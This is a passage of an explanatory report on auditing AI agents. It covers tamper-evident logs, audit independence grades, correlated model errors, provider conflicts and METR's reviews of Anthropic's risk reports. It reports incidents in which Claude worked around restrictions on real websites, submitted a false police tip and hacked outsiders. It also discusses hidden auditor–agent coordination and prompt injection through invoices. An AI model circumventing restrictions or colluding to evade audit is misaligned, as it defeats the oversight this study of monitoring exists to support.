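| *h*2 | Record 2 | 81d2 | **c47e** |
| *h*3 | Record 3 | 5a60 | 5a60 |
| *h*4 | Record 4 | e91b | e91b |
| *h*12 | *h*1 and *h*2 | 27c8 | **90f3** |
| *h*34 | *h*3 and *h*4 | b614 | b614 |
| Root | *h*12 and *h*34 | d05e | **1ab7** |

To prove that record 2 belongs to the original log, the log's keeper gives the auditor the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of *h*1, *h*34 and their positions in the tree. The auditor hashes the record to get *h*2, combines it with *h*1 to get *h*12, then combines that with *h*34 to get the root. The record is unchanged if the root is d05e, but something has changed if it is 1ab7.

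A log of a million records needs only about 20 codes in each proof. The auditor also doesn't have to read the other records, which may contain personal data. (Someone might guess a short, predictable record and check the guess by hashing it, so a careful design adds a random value to each record first.)

### Why the root needs a witness

The tree doesn't help if the provider controls the only copy of the root. The provider could change record 2, rebuild the tree and present the new root, 1ab7, as the original. It could also show one version of the log to the manufacturer and another to the auditor, each with a matching root. An outside witness prevents both by keeping signed, dated copies of the roots and letting others compare them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses a similar approach.

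As the log grows, the witness needs to check that each new root still includes the old records. Suppose four more records arrive the next night. The new root is a hash of the old root, d05e, combined with a code for the four new records. The provider can give the witness that code as a consistency proof, and the witness can hash it together with d05e and compare the result with the new root. If someone had altered record 2 in the meantime, the result would not match the new root.

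The manufacturer could act as its own witness by saving every root. This would protect it if the provider rewrote the log, but it might not persuade the bank in a dispute if the manufacturer and provider both had a reason to change the same record. A separate witness would be more convincing, provided it didn't collude with either of them.

If the provider sends a root every hour on the hour, it could change record 2 at any time between 02:15 and 03:00 without breaking a proof. Sending roots more often shortens this period. But if the provider invents an approval at 08:40 and includes it in the next root, the tree will preserve the false record.

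### What attested execution adds

Attested execution makes it harder to invent records before they enter the log. The agent's software runs in an enclave, a part of the processor designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. The processor hashes the code and settings and signs a report containing the hash, using a key protected by its hardware. The report also identifies the key that the agent's software will use to sign its records.

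Ghanem and Al-Bander say an auditor must check that the code and settings match a published version and that the signing key belongs to that code. The auditor must then check that each important record has a valid signature and an inclusion proof, and that the roots are consistent with one another. A provider can't pass off a manually written approval as a record this software produced unless it can break the enclave's protection.

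One logical analysis applies these checks to a procurement agent much like the manufacturer's. With ordinary provider logs, an operator can rewrite the agent's list of exceptions without detection, but a witnessed log exposes the change. The analysis did not include a test on a working agent, though this particular result follows directly from how the proofs work.

Even an attested record can be wrong or incomplete. If a thief logs in as the finance manager, the software will record an approval under the manager's name. The enclave will also sign a tool's false report that a payment went through. If nobody programmed the software to log changes to the €10,000 limit, it won't record them. An enclave around the loop also doesn't prove which model answered a call unless the model's computation is verifiable. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who base their grades of evidence independence partly on these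 differences, describe such verification as still maturing.

### Comparing separate records

Reconciliation, which means comparing records from different sources, can reveal some of the omissions and false results that cryptography misses. The manufacturer could route its agent's tool calls through a server it controls (a gateway) and give each payment a unique number. It could then compare the gateway's log with the provider's session history and the bank's records.

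| Where the €48,000 payment appears | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Provider, gateway and bank | The records agree, though the payment could still be a mistake |
| Provider and gateway only | The bank rejected the payment, or has not processed it yet |
| Gateway and bank only | The provider's log has a gap, or someone removed the record |
| Bank only | Someone used the agent's login outside the gateway, or both other logs failed |
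| Provider only | The request never reached the gateway, or the record is false |

The comparison should start from the bank's list as well as the provider's, because checking only the payments in the provider's log would never reveal one that the log had missed. The bank is also less likely to share the provider's faults or have a reason to hide them. The gateway's records are weaker evidence for an outside auditor because the manufacturer controls the gateway.

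Unique numbers work better than timestamps for matching events. In Anthropic's transcripts, several messages can share a timestamp, and messages from cloud sessions can appear slightly out of order. Anthropic includes the same user and organisation identifiers in OpenTelemetry events and Compliance API records so customers can join the two. Matching records across providers takes more work without a common format.

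When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, the customer can add a more independent source of evidence. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a beta feature that runs the customer's own security sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine. The sensor can report activity in the virtual machine that never reaches Anthropic, but it doesn't cover cloud sessions.

Some activity takes place entirely inside the provider, so the customer has little to compare with the provider's logs. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* offers eligible API customers a record each time an Anthropic employee views their prompts or responses. The record includes the employee's team, but not their name, the reason for the access, and a message ID that the customer can match with its own log. The service doesn't log automated processing or cover Cowork.

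A customer that controls its own encryption key can also check when Anthropic used it, because the cloud host that stores the key keeps a log. But Anthropic's systems keep a copy of the key for short periods, so an employee may view a message without creating a new log entry. The log can therefore support or cast doubt on Anthropic's account, but it can't confirm every viewing.

Reconciliation is weakest for actions that leave no record elsewhere. If an agent copies figures from an invoice into its own notes, neither the bank nor the order database will have a record of it. Two logs can also contain the same error, for example when both depend on the same faulty program to report events.

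### Privacy, storage and delay

Better records create new copies of sensitive information. Anthropic's transcripts don't mask passwords or personal data, so a compliance officer investigating one invoice might see an employee's medical information from the same session. The OpenTelemetry stream leaves out most content by default but always includes folder paths. It also always includes users' email addresses when the customer gets Cowork directly from Anthropic. Customers can filter both at the collector.

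Deleting records sooner protects privacy but weakens later investigations. According to Anthropic's *Visibility*, a customer's retention period applies across the organisation, so if one department needs a shorter period, every department gets it. A company could keep a record's hash after deleting the contents and use it to check a copy that someone else produced, but it couldn't reconstruct the record from the hash.

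Storage costs depend heavily on how much text the company keeps. Suppose the invoice agent handles 500 invoices a night and receives twelve tool results for each. Keeping the first 10,000 bytes of every result would take at most 60 megabytes a night, while keeping up to 1 MiB of each could take more than 6 gigabytes. A company that runs its own collector has to store and secure this data itself, whereas the provider does that work for provider-held logs.

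Records also take time to become available for checking. Events in Anthropic's activity feed usually appear within a minute and transcripts within minutes, but records of employee access can take two business days. Anthropic warns that if each search for updated sessions covers only the time since the previous search began, it can permanently miss a session whose final call was still being processed. Software that collects transcripts therefore needs to overlap its searches by a few minutes and remove the duplicates.

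Anthropic offers Enterprise customers inference hooks for chat, Cowork and Claude Code. These send each prompt to the customer's own security server, and Claude answers only if the server approves it. The server could also keep a separate record of the prompts. However, the check delays every prompt, and the customer must decide whether Claude may answer when the server is down.

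## How can the independence of an audit be measured?

Good records are of little use if whoever checks them overlooks what matters. Suppose the manufacturer's internal audit team, which didn't set up the invoice agent, has a second AI agent check the first one's work from the provider's logs. If both agents run on the same model, the second may miss a fake invoice that the first missed, even though the check looks fairly independent because a separate team runs it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence on three scales.

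### Three scales

An audit can be graded from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence. Principal independence is the degree to which someone other than the audited party controls and pays the auditor. Substrate independence is the degree to which the auditor uses different models, tools, guardrails and hosting from the system it audits. Evidence independence is the degree to which neither the audited party nor its provider or host could have altered the evidence unnoticed.

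| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, with shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Provider logs, which the agent can't edit but the provider or operator can |
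| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different company's model and different tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a tamper-evident log with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, fixed-rule checks that others can repeat, and a separate route to the data | As grade 2, but the records come from attested execution or verifiable computation |

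The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The manufacturer's audit gets 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because an attacker needs only one weak point. A regulator's auditor could have no conflict of interest and still miss a fault because the records were false.

Under these rules, an audit that relies on a platform provider's ordinary logs can't get an overall grade above 1, whoever pays for it. The substrate grade also can't exceed 1 if either side doesn't disclose which models, tools and guardrails it uses, because Ghanem and Al-Bander don't give credit for unknown components.

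### When two reviewers miss the same fault

The case for the substrate scale rests on a formula from probability theory. Let *p*A be the probability that the invoice agent misses a fault, and *p*B the probability that its auditor does. Then:

Pr(both miss) = *p*A · *p*B + ρ · √( *p*A(1 − *p*A) · *p*B(1 − *p*B) )

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and 1% of faults get past both. If ρ is 0.44, about 5% do. If ρ is 1, the full 10% do, so the auditor catches nothing the other missed.

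A related formula estimates how many independent opinions a panel of *n* reviewers is worth:

*n*eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. In a second test, where the judges chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes.

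Adding judges barely helps, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.44, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit like the manufacturer's would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle see. They borrow the beta factor from engineers who study backup safety systems. Here it is the share of one reviewer's misses that the other reviewer also misses because of a common cause. They set it at 0.90 for two agents on the same model.

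Imagine 1,000 faulty invoices, of which the agent misses 10%, or 100.

1. Of those 100, 90 have a common cause, and the second agent misses all of them.
2. The invoice agent missed the other 10 by chance, out of the remaining 910 faults. That is a chance miss rate of 1.1%. The second agent has the same rate, so it catches 98.9% of the 10, or about 9.9.
3. The audit team reports a fault that its agent has caught with probability 0.6, and 9.9 × 0.6 is 5.9.

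The last step accounts for findings that never leave the organisation. The reporting probability rises to 0.9 for a hired outside firm and 1.0 for an auditor appointed by a third party. The calculation excludes faults that people on the audit team find themselves, so the 5.9% figure doesn't apply to a team that also checks invoices by hand.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then compare several audits on four kinds of fault: a prompt injection that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator's later change to the log, and hidden coordination between the audited agent and the auditing one. An audit's worst case is its lowest detection rate among the four, since an attacker could choose the kind of fault it detects least often.

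| Audit | Principal, substrate, evidence | Overall grade | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, audited model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| External firm, audited model family, tamper-evident log | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% | 46.5% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 55.8% |
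| Grade 2 on every scale | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 56.9% |
| External firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 83.7% |

The external firm using the audited model family catches the same 9.9% of missed faults as the internal team, but reports a larger share of them (90%, or 8.9% of all missed faults). The internal team using different technology has a beta factor of only 0.05. Its reviewer catches 85.9% of missed faults, and the team reports 51.6%. The regulator's auditor does well on the injection and the duplicate invoice, but scores zero on the other two faults because the calculation assumes they leave no trace in ordinary provider logs.

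All these numbers follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander declared, and they don't measure any deployed system. The beta factor of 0.46 for a different company's model comes from Kohli's panel, which judged sentences rather than audits. The 0.05 for grade 3 is the top of the range that an engineering safety standard expects for diverse electronic equipment. No comparable measurement supports the 0.90 for the same model.

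### What survives a change of assumptions

The zeros for provider logs would be the same whatever the percentages, but they depend on the assumption that a rewritten log leaves nothing for the auditor to find. That assumption is too strict if the auditor can compare the log with other records, such as the bank's.

Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the miss rate from 2% to 30% and shrank the differences between substrate grades by up to 75%. Across all 64 combinations of grades, those with a higher overall grade still tended to have a better worst case. They also tried other interpretations of the declared values. Under every one, the external firm with different technology and attested records stayed at or above 45.8%, compared with 0% for the internal team that had neither.

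The exact percentages are much less stable. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the common-cause share varies from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The 51.6% for the internal team on different technology falls to 30.6% if fixed-rule checks don't help with faults outside their rules. The ranking of the audits also changes if the differences between substrate grades shrink by half.

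Very different auditors can also get the same overall grade. Grade 1 includes both the regulator's auditor at 0% and the internal team at 51.6%. Averaging the three grades would be worse, since the average overstated the worst case for 92% of the combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades, which seems right because a buyer who sees only "grade 1" can't tell what to fix.

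Estimates for large panels need particular caution because correlations between pairs of reviewers don't determine how often a whole panel fails, as Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculation, pointed out. For example, suppose nine reviewers each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between each pair. All nine would miss up to 4.6% of faults if there are some that no reviewer can catch, but might miss only 0.9% if faults merely vary in difficulty.

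Finally, the calculation has no term for false alarms. An auditor that flagged every invoice would catch every fault, but the finance team would soon ignore its flags.

### How much do models' errors overlap?

Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

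*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If this trend continues, upgrading both the agent's model and the auditor's would reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

A vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers outvoted correct ones too often.

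Some of this overlap comes from hard questions rather than shared technology. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models 280 chains of 20 coding requests each. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If their failures had been unrelated, each group would have contained fewer than one chain. The difficulty came from particular requests, which could cause a reviewer from any company to fail. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their calculation omits this effect, since it sets the correlation to zero when two reviewers share no components.

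People's errors are also correlated, though apparently less than models' errors. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same sentence tasks. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

### Does choosing another company's model help?

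The substrate scale assumes that errors overlap much less when models come from different companies. At a 10% miss rate, its beta factors imply an error correlation of about 0.68 between different versions of one company's model (grade 1) and 0.43 between models from different companies (grade 2).

Several experiments allow a rough comparison. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured errors among 21 AI judges that checked product data for online shops. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes to test 15 models on true and false claims. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

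| Source | Correlation within a model family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades 1 and 2 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

All three experiments found lower correlations across families, so the order of the grades is right on average. But the drop was smaller than the scale implies, and company names were a poor guide to how correlated a particular pair was. Each of the three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

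Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' test, pairs from one family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, while pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. By the joint-miss formula, the two models' individual error rates and their correlation each contributed 4.9 points within families. Across families, correlation contributed 3.8 points but individual error rates contributed 5.1, so the total fell only slightly. With a second kind of probe on the same set of models, changing families made no difference.

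The specific pair of models mattered far more, with shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29%. The manufacturer would therefore do better to test candidate reviewers on its own invoices than to pick one because a different company made it. A less accurate model from a different company could easily be a worse auditor.

### What happens when models review real work

The studies above mostly compare models that answer the same questions separately. In an audit, one model examines another's finished work, which may make it more likely to detect a mistake.

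Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions without running them. GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems. It fixed 21 of them when it reviewed its own solutions, and Claude fixed 26. Claude failed 10 problems, and each reviewer fixed three of them.

A beta factor of 0.90 would predict about three fixes among GPT-5.5's 33 failures, so the actual figure of 21 seriously challenges that value. It also affects the comparison between audits: if a same-family reviewer caught 64% of missed faults, the external firm in the earlier table would report 57%, more than the internal team's 51.6% on different technology. However, a programming slip may disappear when the model tries again, whereas a prompt injection that works on a model once may well work again. A factor of 0.90 could still be reasonable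 for such attacks, but nobody has measured it for audits of agents.

Reviews can also break correct solutions. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct solutions, so its review lowered the overall pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. Claude broke only three when it reviewed its own solutions.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a clearer benefit from mixing models. It tested reviews of 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also couldn't check the same-model results against the raw output.

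False alarms can even reverse a comparison between auditors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared an auditor from another company with a strong model from the code writer's own company. Neither was simply better, because whichever flagged more defective programs also flagged more correct ones. When only serious objections counted, the outside auditor flagged 30.0% of defective programs, 26.4 percentage points more than the same-company model, but it also flagged 16.0% of correct programs, against 3.3% for the same-company model. When any objection counted, the same-company model flagged more defective programs (59.1% against 34.5%) and more correct ones (34.0% against 19.3%).

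Cuadron and Gupta tested this trade-off with the same ten recent models as reviewers. Lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Given a wrong and a correct solution to the same request, the reviewers judged both correctly in only 4–19% of cases. Swapping a lenient reviewer for a strict one from another company would catch more faults, but mostly by rejecting more code overall, whether correct or wrong.

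### Do models favour their own work?

A model could detect a fault and still grade work like its own too generously. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine AI judges that marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after accounting for each model's accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The cause may be partly error rather than favoritism, since a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will mark it correct whichever model wrote it.

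*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference by comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

The evidence is mixed on whether hiding authorship stops judges from favouring their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring, and that labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. But in a medical test reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the author's identity made little difference. Removing the author's name from a report takes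 almost no effort, so the manufacturer should do it, but it shouldn't expect this to make an auditor impartial when the auditor and the author are the same model.

### Measuring shared misses directly

Fixed-rule checks avoid many of these problems because they don't use a model's judgement, but they catch only what their rules cover. Dong ran software that traced each number in a report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their sources, but none of the 25 in which someone had falsified the report, results and log to agree with each other. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. For the manufacturer, a rule that compares invoices with orders would always catch a mismatched total, but would miss a fraud if both documents had been changed to match. Using both fixed rules and AI auditors therefore makes sense.

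Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The manufacturer could ask two reviewers whether an invoice's bank details match its records and then, separately, whether they differ. The test can't detect a consistent mistake, in which both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

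Planting known faults gives a fuller answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose doing this with test agents and auditors at every substrate grade, including panels of at least three reviewers. The manufacturer could run a smaller version by mixing 200 faulty invoices with 300 good ones. Suppose the invoice agent misses 40 of the faulty invoices, and an auditor catches 22 of those but wrongly flags 9 good ones. The auditor's catch rate is 55% and its false-alarm rate is 3%, whichever company made its model. With only 40 missed faults, the true catch rate could be from about 40% to 69%, so the manufacturer would need a larger test to choose between two similar auditors.

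## What conflicts of interest arise, and do outside reviewers cure them?

Planting faults measures how well an auditor can find them, but an auditor can find a fault and not report it. A model provider that runs a customer's oversight may have reasons to stay silent, because the fault may lie in its own product. A conflict of interest means a firm can gain from doing a job badly. It doesn't prove that the firm has done so, and the evidence is better for some conflicts than others.

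### Earning from usage it may need to restrict

Suppose the invoice agent can't read a supplier's scan and requests the same lookup 300 times. A guardrail that stops it after ten attempts saves the manufacturer money but reduces the revenue of the provider, which charges for tokens. Strict default permissions can also hurt the provider's sales by making an agent look less capable in a trial.

There is little direct evidence that providers weaken guardrails for this reason. Anthropic's advice to give Claude generous access at first and the almost unrestricted internet access in its default sandbox would be consistent with this motive, but both also make the product easier to set up. Providers also sometimes restrict use at their own expense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a reply that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to a critic, listing safety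 measures that had cost the company a lot commercially, including strong safeguards against biological weapons.

That defence works better for catastrophes than for a runaway invoice agent. A provider whose model helped someone build a weapon could lose its whole business, whereas hardly anyone but the manufacturer would notice 290 wasted lookups. For everyday waste, the manufacturer's best protection is a spending limit it enforces itself.

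### Grading its own model

Reports on an agent's errors and blocked actions also affect how well its model sells. A provider that writes these reports can choose the most flattering of several accurate descriptions, and so benefit without falsifying anything.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report may be an example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly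 two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but gave readers a calmer impression than METR thought the evidence justified.

Internal checks could restrain this kind of choice, but companies have promised few of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI companies' published policies on catastrophic risks. The median score was 18%, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

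The best reply to concerns about these conflicts is that customers can do some of the grading themselves. If a provider reported a 99% success rate and the manufacturer's planted invoices showed 80%, the manufacturer would know to distrust the report. But it couldn't check claims about an unreleased model, or about how often the provider's classifiers miss attacks on other customers.

### Deciding whether to disclose its own failures

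A provider that discovers a gap in its logs has to decide whether to tell customers. Microsoft chose not to after the Copilot flaw.

Anthropic has published more about its own failures. On 9 October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

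Slow detection suggests weak monitoring, which even an honest provider can have, whereas slow reporting is a choice. Anthropic was overseeing its own use of its own model, so it couldn't use the excuse that a customer held half of the records. The police had the tip all along but couldn't easily tell where it came from. An agent ID naming Anthropic might have let them complain the same day.

Some failures last much longer. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The provider also gets to explain a failure first. Mowshowitz recounts a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei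 accepted that the company could have handled it better.

In Anthropic's defence, people know about the police tip and the classifier gap because it published them. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must have slowed some of its work. Reputation gives a provider a reason to be open, since customers may forgive a fault more readily than a cover-up. Liability can encourage or discourage disclosure, because hiding a failure can make a later lawsuit worse but admitting it gives claimants evidence. Ranking providers by the number of failures they disclose would be a mistake, because it would favour the most secretive one.

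### Favouring its own models

A platform can steer customers towards its owner's models, for example by making them the default or testing competitors' models more harshly. This matters most on platforms such as OpenAI's Frontier that also manage other firms' agents. Some of this steering could be unintentional, since AI judges sometimes favour their own work.

The concern became more concrete on 9 March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications by attacking them. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* explains that the software interacts with an application as a user or attacker would. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to refine the next test. The manufacturer could use a tool like this to send its agent invoices with hidden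 instructions and see whether any trigger a payment.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. The Next Web notes that Promptfoo's website also listed teams at Anthropic and Google as users. OpenAI was therefore buying a tool that its competitors used to test their products.

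OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier once the deal closed. The platform would have built-in security tests and reports that help customers document their testing for compliance. When a Frontier customer uses OpenAI's own agents, one company would supply the model, the permissions, the logs and the tests of how well they all work.

Both sides promised to continue the open-source version, and the founders said it would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". Neither statement gave an end date or a way to measure whether the support was good enough. Still, this promise is easier to check than most, because users can see in the public code whether new models from Anthropic and Google get support as quickly as OpenAI's. If the project declines, other developers can copy the code and keep developing it.

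OpenAI could keep the promise and still favour its own platform. The founders plan to integrate their technology "within the model and infrastructure layers". Outside users of the open-source tool can't reach those layers on other firms' systems, so OpenAI's agents might get deeper tests than anyone else's. OpenAI could also train its models against Promptfoo's attacks, which would make them safer against those attacks but make comparisons with other models misleading. A customer choosing between models should therefore include some tests that no provider has seen.

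### What changes when someone else pays the auditor

The best evidence on who should hire auditors comes from factory pollution. In Gujarat, India, many factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which kept this system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

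Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied, and even those who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

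The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment or the common pool would achieve alone. Conditions are also less favourable for AI audits than they were in Gujarat. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, technicians could measure the same chimney again with the same instrument, and the regulator could shut a factory down. No agreed limit exists on how often an invoice agent may approve fraudulent invoices, and an auditor who wants to re-examine last month's run usually depends on the provider's records of it.

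The United States addressed a related conflict after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit could have lost Andersen more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of public companies from selling those clients bookkeeping, financial information systems, internal auditing and several other services. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

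A similar rule for AI agents would let a provider sell guardrails and logs but not certify that they work. An outside party would have to do that, and METR's work with Anthropic is the best-documented attempt so far.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, under terms that have varied. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public report. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR worked unpaid, but Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

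October's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

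The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only a reviewer with private access could have found this. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they would have had no way to find a failure that the company had overlooked or left out of that report.

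In November, METR published two documents based on much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers, but did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

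Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what was missing, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Even if the redactions were justified, outsiders know only that a reviewer has seen the evidence, and they have to decide how far to trust that reviewer.

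### Evaluators inside the laboratories

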